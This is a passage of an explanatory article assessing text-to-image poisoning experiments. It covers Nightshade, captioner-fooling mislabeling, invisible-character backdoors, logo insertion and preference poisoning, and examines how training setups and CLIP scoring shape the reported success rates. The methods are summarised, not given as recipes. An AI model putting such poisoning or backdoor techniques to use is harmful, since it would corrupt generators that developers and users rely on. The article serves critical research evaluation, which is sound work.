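# How far can text-to-image poisoning experiments be trusted? Training setups, success measures and test prompts

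## What is a text-to-image poisoning experiment?

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL·E turn a written prompt into a picture. Their developers train them on very large collections of captioned images, many of which come from the open web, so anyone who posts images online may contribute to the training data. In data poisoning, someone deliberately plants images in that data so that the finished generator draws the wrong thing. In a poisoning experiment, researchers poison a generator that they train themselves. They add a known number of planted image-caption pairs (poison samples) to a dataset, train the generator on it, generate pictures with it and count how many come out wrong.

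The result is usually a single percentage, the attack success rate. Reading it properly takes some knowledge of how these generators learn.

### How a generator learns from captions

Most of the generators in these studies are latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to reduce the computation needed for training. An image encoder compresses each picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, its latent representation. In one of the settings tested in the paper, each side shrinks by a factor of eight, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. A matching decoder turns such grids back into pictures. A text encoder turns the caption into a list of vectors, and a denoiser learns to connect these vectors with the grids.

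A training step goes like this. The encoder converts an image into its latent z. The training program adds random noise ε, a little or a lot depending on a randomly drawn step number t, and passes the noisy version z_t to the denoiser together with t and the encoded caption τ(y). The denoiser has to predict the noise, and training adjusts its weights θ to shrink the average squared error:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

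To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes the predicted noise over many rounds, and decodes what is left.

The caption enters the denoiser through cross-attention. A cross-attention layer computes a query vector for each location in the noisy grid, and a key vector and a value vector for each element of the encoded caption. It compares the queries with the keys, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and gives each location the weighted sum of the values. In symbols, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of the key vectors. Over many training examples, the denoiser learns to associate the vector for "dog" with the latents of dog images.

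Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder jointly with the denoiser. In the Stable Diffusion models that poisoning researchers mostly use, the text and image encoders both stay fixed (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*), so poisoned data changes only the denoiser. The training loss doesn't measure whether a caption is true. A photograph of a cat captioned "a dog on a lawn" therefore moves the weights towards drawing cats for "dog", just as a correct pair would move them towards drawing dogs.

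### CLIP, the usual judge

CLIP is a separate model that does not generate images. It has an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs lie in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairings and lowers it for the N² − N false ones.

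Poisoning studies use CLIP scores and CLIP classifiers to grade thousands of pictures without human help. A CLIP score is the cosine similarity between one image and one text. A CLIP classifier picks the label from a fixed list that best fits an image. Some of the generators under test also use CLIP's text encoder, so a generator and the model that grades its images can share a component.

### Two ways to poison a word

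Suppose an attacker wants a generator to draw cats when users ask for dogs. "Dog" is then the target concept and "cat" the destination concept. (The papers disagree on these names; Ding and colleagues use "target" for the replacement.)

Dirty-label poison pairs an ordinary image with the wrong caption, such as a photograph of a cat with a caption about a dog. A person would notice the mismatch, and automatic checks can often find it. Clean-label poison hides the mismatch. The image looks like a dog and is captioned "dog", but small changes to its pixels make the image encoder produce a latent close to that of a cat. The denoiser receives this latent instead of the pixels, so in effect it trains on a cat captioned "dog".

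Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* that this disguise requires an attacker to know the feature space of the model under attack, and that images made for one model will probably have little effect on others. Their own attack targets the captions. Many developers now use a vision-language model, a system that can describe pictures in words, to caption their training images. Wu and colleagues altered images so that this model would describe them wrongly. For example, an altered photograph of a cat gets a caption about a dog, so the developer's own software produces something very like a dirty-label pair.

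### The Nightshade claim

Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago drew attention to text-to-image poisoning with Nightshade, which they presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They reported that about 100 poison samples were enough to control what SDXL, then the newest Stable Diffusion model, generated for a prompt. SDXL is a large latent diffusion model, with a denoiser three times larger than its predecessors' and a second text encoder (Podell, English and colleagues, *SDXL*, 2023).

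A Nightshade image is clean-label poison. It looks like an ordinary picture of the target concept, but the image encoder represents it much like a picture of the destination concept. Shan and colleagues thought so few of these images could suffice because little of the training data relates to any single word. A dataset may hold hundreds of millions of images, but only a small fraction of them concern dogs, and an attacker targeting dogs has to outweigh only that fraction.

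The argument is reasonable, but the headline can suggest more than the experiment showed. Ding and colleagues, who belong to the same Chicago group, worked with three finished Stable Diffusion models, including SDXL, and put the original training data of each at more than 170 million pairs. A hundred images would be less than one in a million of that. In the SDXL experiment, though, the hundred images went into a far smaller update set, the new data that researchers use to train a finished model further. The figure of a hundred images is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which dataset they were added to.

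### One experiment, choice by choice

Wu and colleagues reported that 125 poison samples per concept gave an attack success rate of 95% on Stable Diffusion 2.1. A figure like this depends on many decisions in the experiment's design.

They began with a finished model and trained it further because this took less time. On one high-end processor, their smallest model took ten days to train from scratch, while the further training of Stable Diffusion 2.1 took little more than one. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a paper about a different kind of attack, reviews earlier work and describes poisoning of text-to-image models as mostly confined to this fine-tuning stage. It is hard to predict how starting from a finished model affects the result. Such a model already links "dog" firmly to dogs, and the poison must undo that link. But the images that built the link are absent from the new training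 unless someone puts them back.

The update set held 12,500 pairs, of which 3,125 (25%) were poison, with 125 for each of 25 concepts. Each correctly captioned dog image among the clean pairs counteracts the attack, so a larger clean set, or one with a higher share of dog images, should lower the success rate.

The number of poison samples is the choice that everyone reports. With 25 per concept instead of 125, the success rate was 58%. These counts understate how many images an attacker would need to plant, because Wu and colleagues included only images that had already fooled the captioner. About 91% of attempts did so on this dataset, so an attacker who wanted 125 working samples would have to plant around 137.

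Training length deserves more attention than it gets. The model trained for 5,000 steps of 256 pairs each, so training used each of the 12,500 pairs in the update set, including the poison samples, about 100 times. A shorter run might well have produced a weaker effect. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) offers some evidence that timing matters. It tested an attack that makes a model reproduce a copyrighted picture in response to a special trigger prompt, and recorded the first pass through the data at which the attack worked. The attack worked earlier when the share of poison was higher. If training had stopped before that pass, the same poison would have been recorded as a failure.

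Wu and colleagues took their test prompts from captions in a held-out part of the same image collection. They chose captions in which the target word names the main object or action, and generated ten images for each of the 25 concepts. Prompts that resemble the captions in the update set probably favour the attack more than prompts a member of the public might type.

The last part of the experiment is the scoring rule. A CLIP classifier assigned each image one of 100 labels, and any label other than the target concept counted as a success for the attacker. A shapeless smear therefore counts as much as a clear picture of a cat. The ordinary Stable Diffusion 2.1 model, which had not been attacked, scored about 9% under this rule, so the 95% should be compared with that baseline.

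### Did the poison do it, and would it do it elsewhere?

Doubts about a poisoning result concern either its internal validity or its external validity, terms used in many research fields. Internal validity is whether the poison, rather than something else, caused the wrong pictures in the experiment. External validity is whether the same poison would have the same effect on another model trained differently and on different data.

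For internal validity, the obvious rival explanation is the further training itself, because training a finished model on a small new dataset can damage it without any attacker. A control can test for this, using a copy of the model that gets the same training without the poison. Wu and colleagues ran something close to such a control. When they trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on clean images, with captions from a mix of three captioners, it produced wrong pictures 10% of the time, practically the same rate as the untouched model. Clean further training is therefore a poor explanation for the 95% rate.

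Ding and colleagues ran a small demonstration with better controls. They further trained three copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20,000 image-text pairs each. The first copy got no poison, the second got 200 poison samples linking "fish" to bicycles, and the third got 200 linking "bird" to chandeliers. All three then received the prompt "a photo of bird" with the same random seed, so generation began from identical noise. The first two copies produced a bird and the third produced a chandelier. Cross-attention maps, which show the part of the picture that the model ties to a given word, outlined a bird in the first two cases and a chandelier in the third.

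The fish model rules out the possibility that any poison would spoil birds by damaging the model generally. When Ding and colleagues poisoned 100 concepts at once, with dirty-label samples making up 8% of the update set, the share of acceptable pictures for words that had not been attacked fell from 90% to 66%. For attacked words it was 64%. With more concepts, the damage grows into the whole-model collapse that their title calls "implosion". Wu and colleagues attacked only 25 concepts, but at three times that poison share, and they counted any wrong picture as a success, so some of their 95% could be general damage. The percentage alone cannot separate general damage from the intended effect, but they also observed that pictures from SDXL often matched the destination concept, which suggests that much of the effect was the intended one.

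The chandelier test is strong evidence that poison can change what a model generates for a word. It used only one prompt, so it can't show how often the poison works, and it provides little evidence about whether the result would hold in other settings. The poison made up 1% of a small dataset used to update an already trained model. Better controls on the same experiment would not show whether 200 poison samples would have the same effect among millions of clean image-text pairs.

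An attack can pass every check within its own experiment and still have no effect under a different training process. Wu and colleagues looked up how the makers of 13 well-known generators obtained their captions. Every model since DALL·E 3 in 2023 whose makers disclosed their method had used a vision-language model to write the captions. That step would undo a plain dirty-label sample, such as a picture of a cat captioned "dog", because the vision-language model would replace "dog" with "cat" before training began.

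## What do most studies train, and what success do they report?

Researchers who poison an image generator nearly always start with a pretrained model, usually a version of Stable Diffusion, and train it further on a small dataset. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Nightshade* that no earlier poisoning attack on a diffusion model had trained one from scratch, because of the expense. They trained one of their four models from scratch, as did Wu and colleagues in their mislabeling study, which also used four. The other six models, and every model in the five further studies below, were pretrained before the poisoning began.

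The studies update their models on anywhere from five images to about 100,000 image-text pairs, and poisoned samples make up anywhere from less than 0.1% to 100% of that data. Two studies can therefore report the same success rate after very different experiments.

### Nightshade

For continued training, Shan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, a diffusion model with a different architecture. They updated each one on random pairs from LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned web images, with some poison samples mixed in. Across the study they attacked 121 concepts, made up of 91 objects and 30 art styles.

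With 50 poison samples, roughly 70% to 80% of the pictures for the attacked word came out wrong, and with 200, more than 84% did. When the researchers made 200 poison samples with the same model that they then attacked, a CLIP classifier marked 87% of the pictures as wrong for Stable Diffusion 2, 91% for SDXL and 90% for DeepFloyd. It marked fewer than 8% as wrong for untouched models.

The abstract's claim that fewer than 100 samples can "completely control" what SDXL draws for a prompt goes somewhat beyond these results. In a separate test on SDXL, 100 samples gave an average success rate of 85%, so about one picture in seven still passed as what the prompt asked for. It took 300 samples to reach 97%.

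Shan and colleagues also tried plain dirty-label poison on the same three models, and needed 750 samples to reach 85% and 1,000 to pass 90%. Another of their tests suggests that disguising the poison does not in itself make it stronger. They disguised poison with Glaze, an earlier tool that alters artists' pictures to hinder imitation of their style, and a successful attack took 800 samples, about as many as with no disguise.

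The Nightshade paper attributes the attack's advantage to the consistency of its samples. Ordinary cat photographs differ in pose, background and lighting, and their captions vary too, so the changes they make to the model's weights partly cancel out. Nightshade's samples all imitate very typical pictures of the destination concept, and their captions concentrate on the target concept, so their changes add up. The "100 samples" are therefore carefully matched, and a similar number of mislabeled pictures from the web would probably have much less effect.

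### 100,000 pairs or 50,000?

Shan and colleagues give conflicting sizes for the update set. They report 100,000 clean pairs for each of the three models in the main text, including the table of training configurations, but 50,000 for each in the appendix. The main text repeats its figure several times, which is a reason to prefer it, but researchers also tend to record the settings they actually used in an appendix.

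In an attack on one word, a hundred poison samples make up only about 0.1% of the larger set and 0.2% of the smaller one. The size of the set has a more noticeable effect on the number of clean pictures that counteract the attack. Shan and colleagues put the share of "dog" images in this kind of data at about 0.1%, which would mean around 100 clean dog pictures in the larger set and around 50 in the smaller.

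The discrepancy matters most for the attack on many words at once. The paper reports severe damage to SDXL as a whole after poisoning 250 concepts with 100 samples each, or 25,000 poison samples in total. The poison share is 20% if these were added to 100,000 clean pairs, but 33% if they were added to 50,000. Readers need to know which number of clean pairs was used to tell how much poison it takes to cause whole-model collapse.

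### Mislabeled captions

The mislabeling study used a much smaller update set, a quarter of which was poison spread over 25 concepts. Wu and colleagues also trained separate copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with fewer poison samples. The shares below assume that the update set held 12,500 pairs each time.

| Poison samples per concept | Poison share of update set | Attack success rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
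| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 25 | 5% | 58% |
| 50 | 10% | 82% |
| 75 | 15% | 87% |
| 100 | 20% | 89% |
| 125 | 25% | 95% |

Most of the gain comes early. The first 50 samples raise the rate by 73 percentage points and the next 75 by only 13. (In their text, Wu and colleagues describe the result for 25 samples as more than 60%, but the figure in their table is 58%.)

The attack did about as well on larger models, with success rates of 94% on SDXL and 99% on FLUX, a newer generator whose denoiser is a transformer. All three models trained for 5,000 steps, but the larger ones processed fewer images per step. That works out to about 100 passes through the update set for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 for SDXL and 25 for FLUX, so FLUX had the highest success rate after the fewest passes. Bigger or newer models may pick up poison faster, but the comparison can't establish this because the three models also differ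 in architecture and original training data.

Wu and colleagues repeated the Stable Diffusion 2.1 test with two image collections and three captioning models, and the success rate stayed between 88% and 98%. They also compared their altered images with plain dirty-label pairs. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the altered images succeeded 95% of the time and the plain pairs 85%. On SDXL the gap was one point, and on FLUX the plain pairs were ahead by one point. For the larger models, the captions seem to account for nearly all of the attack's success.

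Together, the two Chicago studies suggest that poison's share of the whole update set is a poor guide to an attack's strength. With 50 samples per concept, Shan and colleagues reported success rates of 70% to 80% when the share was 0.1% or less, and Wu and colleagues reported 82% when it was 10%. The success rates are similar even though the shares differ at least a hundredfold. This fits the argument that poison has to outweigh only the clean images of the same concept, but the comparison is not a clean test because the studies also differed in poison type, concepts and training schedule.

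Another result from Wu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had commercial captioning services from Microsoft and Google caption altered images for four concepts instead of 25, again with 125 successful samples per concept. The success rates were 82% and 73%, even though the poison share was only 4% if the update set was still 12,500 pairs.

### Very small update sets

Some studies use update sets so small that the poison makes up most or all of the data. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to make Stable Diffusion 2 produce hateful memes when a user asked for "a photo of a cat". (This is a different Wu from the one who led the mislabeling study.) They trained the model on 5, 10, 20 or 50 variants of a meme, each with that caption, going through the set 40 times. The basic version of the attack used no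 clean images.

Instead of a success rate, they reported how similar the generated pictures were to the meme, as measured by BLIP, a model that compares images in much the same way as CLIP. With five poison samples captioned as a cat, the average similarity was 77% for one meme and 53% for another, a cartoon frog. With more samples, the first meme's average rose to 81%. For the frog, captioning the five samples "cartoon frog" instead of "cat" raised the average to 85%. On the same kind of scale, the untouched model's pictures of cats and trucks were already about 60% similar to each other, so a score of 53% is weak evidence of any resemblance, while 77% is more convincing.

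After training only on poison, the model also began to produce meme-like pictures when asked for dogs, aeroplanes and trucks. Wu, Yu and colleagues tracked overall quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they match better. It rose from about 40 to 92 after training on 20 copies of one meme. When a single clean photograph of a dog was added to those 20 images, it was only 49. Since one clean picture can change the outcome that much, a result from such a small set is very weak evidence about a dataset in which clean pictures vastly outnumber the poison.

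In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to make SDXL add a company logo to its pictures whatever the prompt. They inserted logos into the training images and left the captions unchanged. Their main update set was 3,000 pictures generated with Midjourney, and they trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) instead of the whole denoiser. The logo appeared in 10.5% of the generated pictures when a quarter of the training images carried it, 26% when half did, and 45% when all did. A second update set of 78 tarot cards gave similar rates.

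These rates are low for such high poison shares, but the task is also harder, since the logo has to appear for every sort of prompt. The rates rose sharply when Jang and colleagues tied the logo to particular words. With logos only on pictures of backpacks, a logo appeared in 48.5% of the test pictures at a poison share of 5%, and in 78.5% at 25%. When the logo was tied to the phrase "4K, high quality", the rates were 45.5% and 65%. The starting model and the source of the images were the same throughout. Narrowing the target from all prompts to one common word raised the success rate at a 25% share more than sevenfold.

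### Poisoned preferences

Developers now often train a generator further on human preferences. People choose the better of two pictures made for the same prompt, and the developer trains the generator towards the kind of picture they chose. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Kaiwen Duan and colleagues poisoned this training for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their clean data were 44,900 triplets, each with a prompt, a preferred picture and a rejected one. They settled on a poison share of 2%, or about 900 triplets.

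The aim was to add a feature to the picture, for example to make every "CEO" bald or every "fruit" a strawberry. In the best case, the feature appeared in 96.88% of the pictures. That is the highest result across several models, training methods and goals, so it isn't comparable to an average such as the 95% from Wu and colleagues. Many of these features also appear without any attack, since some pictures of fruit contain strawberries anyway, so the rate should be judged by how far it rises above its starting level. One of the two training methods works only if the feature already appears without an attack, because it can only reward a feature that the model occasionally produces.

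### Attacks that need a secret trigger

In all the attacks described so far, an ordinary prompt produces the wrong picture. (Duan and colleagues call words such as "fruit" triggers, but anyone might type them.) Other researchers study backdoors, in which the model behaves normally until the prompt contains a secret word or symbol.

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, used an invisible character as the trigger. They aimed to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw a dog for "a dog", but a cat if the invisible character came first. They trained the model further on 500 image-caption pairs. Half were cat pictures with captions changed to mention dogs and include the trigger. The other half were ordinary dog pictures, which helped to keep normal requests working. Training ran for 8,000 steps of 16 images each,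 so the model processed every picture at least 256 times.

The success rate was 65.8% for turning dogs into cats and 73% for turning motorbikes into bicycles. The same group had more success with a simpler goal, stamping a fixed patch on the corner of the picture, which worked 88.5% to 98.8% of the time.

The 65.8% doesn't show that this attack is weaker than Nightshade. A secret trigger is easier to train in one way, because no clean caption contains it, so the model has no earlier meaning to unlearn and no clean examples counteract the poisoned ones. But the attack must also keep "dog" producing dogs whenever the trigger is absent, which makes it harder, whereas Nightshade can ruin the word altogether. The attackers' powers also differ. Zhai and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the training, and they changed the training objective to keep the new model close to a frozen copy of the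 original. Someone who can only post pictures online can't change the training objective.

That control makes a great difference when one model contains many attacks. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put backdoors for 500 pairs of concepts into one model, as if eight attackers had tampered with it. Each backdoor needs both a rare trigger word and a particular concept, so a request for a stop sign, for example, produces a speed limit sign only if the trigger is present. They reported a success rate of about 95% and that normal prompts still worked well. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 500 ordinary concepts in SDXL, the model produced little more than noise. Wang and colleagues avoided this by choosing triggers that interfered little with one another and by adding training objectives that protect normal prompts. Their 95% is therefore evidence about what someone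 with full access to a model can hide in it, and is of little help in estimating what poisoned web images could do.

### The results side by side

The table below covers the studies of continued training for a single word, phrase or logo. Some counts and shares are simple calculations from the papers' figures.

| Study | What the prompt must contain | Starting model | Update set | Poison samples | Poison share of update set | Headline result |
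|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | An ordinary word | Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, DeepFloyd | 100,000 clean pairs (main text) or 50,000 (appendix) | 50 | 0.05% or 0.1% | 70–80% wrong pictures |
| Shan and colleagues | An ordinary word | The same three | The same | 200 | 0.2% or 0.4% | Over 84% wrong pictures |
| Wu and colleagues | An ordinary word | Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, FLUX | 12,500 pairs | 125 for each of 25 concepts | 25% | 95%, 94% and 99% wrong pictures |
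| Wu, Yu and colleagues | An ordinary word | Stable Diffusion 2 | 5–50 images | 5–50 | 100% | Up to 81% similarity to the meme for "cat" |
| Jang and colleagues | Nothing in particular | SDXL | 3,000 images | 750–3,000 | 25–100% | Logo in 10.5–45% of pictures |
| Jang and colleagues | "Backpack" | SDXL | 3,000 images | 30–750 | 1–25% | Logo in 8.5–78.5% of pictures |
| *The Alignment Illusion* | An ordinary word or phrase | SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 44,900 preference triplets | About 900 | 2% | Feature in up to 96.88% of pictures |
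| Zhai and colleagues | An invisible character and an object word | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 500 pairs | 250 | 50% | 65.8% and 73% altered objects |

The figures in the last column come from several scoring rules, and how much the choice of rule affects them is a separate question. The rows would describe different tasks even if every study used the same rule.

### Why researchers choose continued training

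One reason is the money and time needed to train a model from scratch. Shan and colleagues cite 150,000 processor-hours, or about $600,000, for training the first version of Stable Diffusion. A poisoning study needs many trained models, because each new poison count requires another one. The Stable Diffusion 2.1 results in the table above come from five poisoned models. These would take Wu and colleagues about six days to train on a single high-end processor, compared with 50 days for five small models trained from scratch. Even FLUX, the largest model in their study, took 9.3 days to train further, slightly less than the smallest model took from scratch.

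The other reason is realism. Shan and colleagues argue that companies update existing models with newly collected data. They cite Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, which each continued from an earlier version, and SDXL 1.0, which continued from version 0.9. They also name companies, including NovelAI and Scenario.gg, that train public models further for their own purposes. Duan and colleagues make a similar case for preference training. In their survey of 14 generators, every model since August 2025 with a public technical report had gone through it.

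This is a good argument for studying continued training, but a weaker one for the particular update sets in these experiments. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was developed from an earlier version, but that doesn't show that its developers updated it on 100,000 random pairs, let alone on 12,500 pairs of which a quarter were poison. Developers also can't always reuse old weights. They normally train the new denoiser from scratch when the change is as large as SDXL's bigger denoiser or FLUX's transformer.

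In some of the other studies, the small update set is realistic. Jang and colleagues consider a hobbyist who downloads a shared dataset to teach a model a new style, and 78 tarot cards is a plausible size for that. Zhai and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Wu, Yu and colleagues consider people who download a model that someone else has already tampered with, or who pay an outside firm to do the training. The attacker in these cases can choose any update set and any poison share, so a share of 50% or 100% is not a flaw in the experiment. The poison in Nightshade and the mislabeling attack is supposed to reach a developer through images collected from the web. Their small update sets stand in for larger ones, and may make the attacks look stronger than they would be at that scale.

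## Does starting from a finished model exaggerate the attack?

When researchers start from a finished model, the poison competes directly only with the clean images in the update set. A hundred poison samples make up a much larger share of a small update set than of the hundreds of millions of pairs used to train the original model. The results therefore probably exaggerate what the same samples would do if an attacker had scattered them through the original training data. Even so, some evidence suggests that finished models are slightly harder to poison than new ones.

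### How many clean images compete with the poison?

Shan and colleagues report an average of 986,000 related clean images per attacked concept in original training data of about 600 million pairs, or 0.164% of the data. At the same rate, an update set of 100,000 random pairs would contain about 164 related images. A hundred poison samples would equal 0.01% of the number of related clean images in the original data, but 61% of the number in the update set. If the update set had only 50,000 pairs, the figure given in the paper's appendix, it would contain about 82 related images, fewer than the poison samples.

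Individual words vary widely around the average. The table below repeats the calculation for two of the ten popular Midjourney prompt words in the paper's frequency table. The percentages in the last three columns are 100 poison samples divided by the number of related clean images in each dataset.

| Word | Share of pairs related to it | Poison relative to related images in 600 million pairs | In 100,000 pairs | In 50,000 pairs |
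|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Alien" (rare) | 0.012% | 0.14% of 72,000 | 833% of 12 | 1,667% of 6 |
| Average attacked concept | 0.164% | 0.01% of 986,000 | 61% of 164 | 122% of 82 |
| "Portrait" (common) | 3.28% | 0.0005% of 19.7 million | 3% of 3,280 | 6% of 1,640 |

These estimates depend heavily on which images count as related. Shan and colleagues included pairs whose captions use a different word with a similar meaning, according to CLIP's text encoder. If only captions containing the word itself count, "portrait" falls from 3.28% of pairs to 0.17%, and the number of competing images in the larger update set falls from 3,280 to 170. The word frequencies also come from LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B, while the update sets came from LAION-5B as a whole. SDXL's original data is private, so its word frequencies are unknown.

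Chance also affects how often a concept appears in a training set. When the researchers drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30%. A set of 100,000 pairs expected to contain 12 images of aliens could easily contain 7 or 18.

None of this affects the gap between the two ways of counting. The original data is 6,000 times the size of the larger update set, so the poison's share of it is 6,000 times smaller. Which measure is more accurate depends on how much the model retains from its original training after the update.

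### Why recent images count for more

The original dog photographs shaped the starting weights, but the update doesn't include them, so they can't correct the model when poison shifts its output away from dogs. If the model were trained from scratch on all the data mixed together, clean dog images would keep appearing alongside the poison and counteracting its effect.

Ding and colleagues showed this effect in a generator whose original training data was known. They trained it from scratch on ImageNet, a public collection with about 1,200 photographs in each of 1,000 classes. Then they updated it on 5,000 images, 50 from each of 100 classes. In one version, they mislabeled all the images for 10 of those classes. A separate image classifier recognised the right object in only 1.3% of the pictures generated for the poisoned classes and 72.4% of those for the other classes, compared with 73.5%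 for the other classes when there was no poison.

Training on fifty recent images per class undid what the model had learned from about 1,200 earlier ones. It lost only the classes that the new data contradicted. This wasn't general forgetting of its original training, because most of the unaffected classes were missing from the update set. But the update set had no clean images of the poisoned classes. That made the attack easier than it would be with a random sample of the web, which would include some correct pictures of a common object.

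The same problem of what to count comes up in the theory that Ding and colleagues developed to explain poisoning. They define a dataset's alignment difficulty, AD, as a measure of how hard it is to learn the match between its images and captions:

AD = α·F + (1 − α)·S

F is the average distance between each image and its caption in CLIP's shared space. S is the average difference, over all pairs of samples in the dataset, between how far apart their images are and how far apart their captions are. α is 0.8, so mismatched captions count for most of the total.

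To apply this to an update, they first considered pooling the update set T with the original data T₀. The original data is so much larger that the poison would have almost no effect on the result. They rejected this approach because an update starts from weights that already exist and modifies them, and they proposed a weighted sum instead:

(1 − λ)·AD(T₀) + λ·AD(T)

Here 1 − λ, which they call a memorization factor, is the weight of the older learning. Poison has to be judged against the original data if λ is close to 0, and against the update set if λ is close to 1. They did not estimate λ, which presumably varies between experiments, since longer or more forceful training should preserve less of the older learning.

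### Repeated passes and learning rate

Such training can be long. In the mislabeling study by Wu and colleagues, SDXL was trained for 5,000 steps with 128 images per step, or about 51 passes through the 12,500 pairs. The 125 poison samples for each concept were therefore used about 6,400 times in total.

Repetition gives the whole update set more weight relative to the original training. It doesn't change the balance between poison and clean images within the set, because each image is repeated equally often. A developer who made one pass through the same 12,500 pairs would use each pair once instead of about fifty times, and the same poison might have a much weaker effect.

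The number of presentations can't be the whole explanation, though. Wu and colleagues also trained one smaller model from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, with 500 poison samples per concept. Their appendix gives the same number of steps for this model, at 512 images per step, so it made only about five passes over the data, or about 2,560 poison presentations per concept. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also had about 2,560 per concept when they updated it with 25 poison samples per concept over about 102 passes. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on the model trained from scratch and 58% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was already trained.

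This could mean that a finished model is harder to change, or that a model learns more from 500 different images than from 25 images shown twenty times as often. The two experiments also used different image collections and captioning models. The run from scratch may have been longer than 5,000 steps, in which case it made more than five passes. It reportedly took ten days, while updating Stable Diffusion 2.1 took 1.2 days, supposedly for the same number of steps. The new model processed twice as many images per step, but they were smaller and the two models have the same number of weights, so two or three days would be more plausible.

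The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, so a higher rate lets a small update set override older learning sooner. Wu and colleagues used 0.0001 for all their models. Ding and colleagues used 0.00004, saying they were following the Nightshade study. We can't tell from the rates alone which training was more forceful, because that also depends on the number of steps and the batch size.

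Nightshade does not report the number of steps, the batch size or the learning rate for its continued training. The model could have trained on each of the hundred poison samples once or fifty times. The paper does report the size of the update set, though inconsistently, but how intensively the model was trained on that set may matter just as much.

### Evidence that finished models resist

Shan and colleagues wrote that plain dirty-label poisoning is harder on finished models than on a model trained from scratch. They argued that the finished models had learned each concept from far more clean images, an average of 986,000 compared with 2,260 for the new model. The new model was trained on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public collection of captioned web images.

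| Dirty-label poison samples | Trained from scratch, CLIP classifier | Trained from scratch, human raters | Finished models |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 77% | 82% | Weak effect in SDXL examples |
| 750 | Not reported | Not reported | 85% by both measures |
| 1,000 | 92% | 98% | Over 90% |

The finished models may be a little harder to poison than the new model, but the figures don't show that they are much harder. The sample counts, 750 for the finished models and 500 for the new one, correspond to different success rates, so they can't be compared directly. Linear interpolation between the new model's two CLIP results gives 85% success at about 770 samples, practically the same number as for the finished models. The human ratings suggest a somewhat larger difference, since the same calculation gives about 90% for the new model at 750 samples.

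The similarity is informative because the finished models had seen over 400 times as many related clean images. If those images had kept their full weight, the ratio of 770 poison samples to 2,260 clean images implies that the attack would have needed about 336,000 poison samples against 986,000 clean images. If they had kept no weight, it would have needed only about 56 poison samples against the 164 related images in the update set. It actually needed 750. At the same ratio, 750 poison samples correspond to about 2,200 new clean images of each concept, but the update set contained at most 164. The older images therefore provided roughly as much resistance as 2,000 new ones, or one new image for every 500 that the model had originally seen.

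That figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the models were otherwise equally easy to poison, but they differed in size, design and training data, and perhaps in the number of passes over that data. The second is that the poison needed grows in proportion to the number of clean images. Still, the estimate supports a position between the two ways of counting, in which earlier training makes a model harder to poison, but far less so than the size of the original dataset suggests.

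The results for the optimised Nightshade samples are similar. With 200 of them, the model trained from scratch produced wrong pictures 96% of the time, compared with 87% to 91% for the finished models. Starting from a finished model doesn't seem to give this attack any advantage at the sample counts and dataset sizes the researchers chose. The exaggeration comes from applying the same sample count to the original dataset, where the poison would have to outweigh many more clean images that still had their full effect. In the model trained from scratch, a successful attack took poison equal to about 2% of the related clean images, and 2% of 986,000 is nearly 20,000.

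#### Does the effect wear off?

Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 Nightshade samples and then trained it further on clean pairs only. After 200,000 clean pairs, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time, which suggests that new data does not simply replace old learning.

The effect is evidently durable, and poison can matter even when it isn't in the latest batch of data. But the test used 500 poison samples, five times the number in the headline claim. At the average rate, 200,000 random pairs contain only about 330 images related to the attacked concept, which is fewer than the poison samples. The paper also doesn't give the length or learning rate of the clean training, so it isn't clear how much of the damage that training could have repaired.

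The result fits the researchers' view that Nightshade samples are unusually consistent, so each one changes the model more than an ordinary photograph does. A brief or gentle round of clean training could also explain it. Repeating the clean images as many times as the earlier run repeated the poison would help distinguish these explanations.

#### Small poison shares without a finished model

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes an experiment that doesn't depend on a small update set. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, and trained a CLIP model on the entire collection for 32 passes. The poison made up only 0.00025% of the training data, but the attack changed CLIP's label for a chosen image 60% of the time.

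A tiny share of a huge dataset can therefore be enough for some attacks. But this one aimed to change how CLIP classified a single image, and the training data probably held very little about that image that contradicted the poisoned examples. An attack on "dog", by contrast, has to overcome every clean picture of a dog in the training data. CLIP also learns to match images with text rather than to generate images, so the result is only indirect evidence about image generators.

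### Does the whole model collapse either way?

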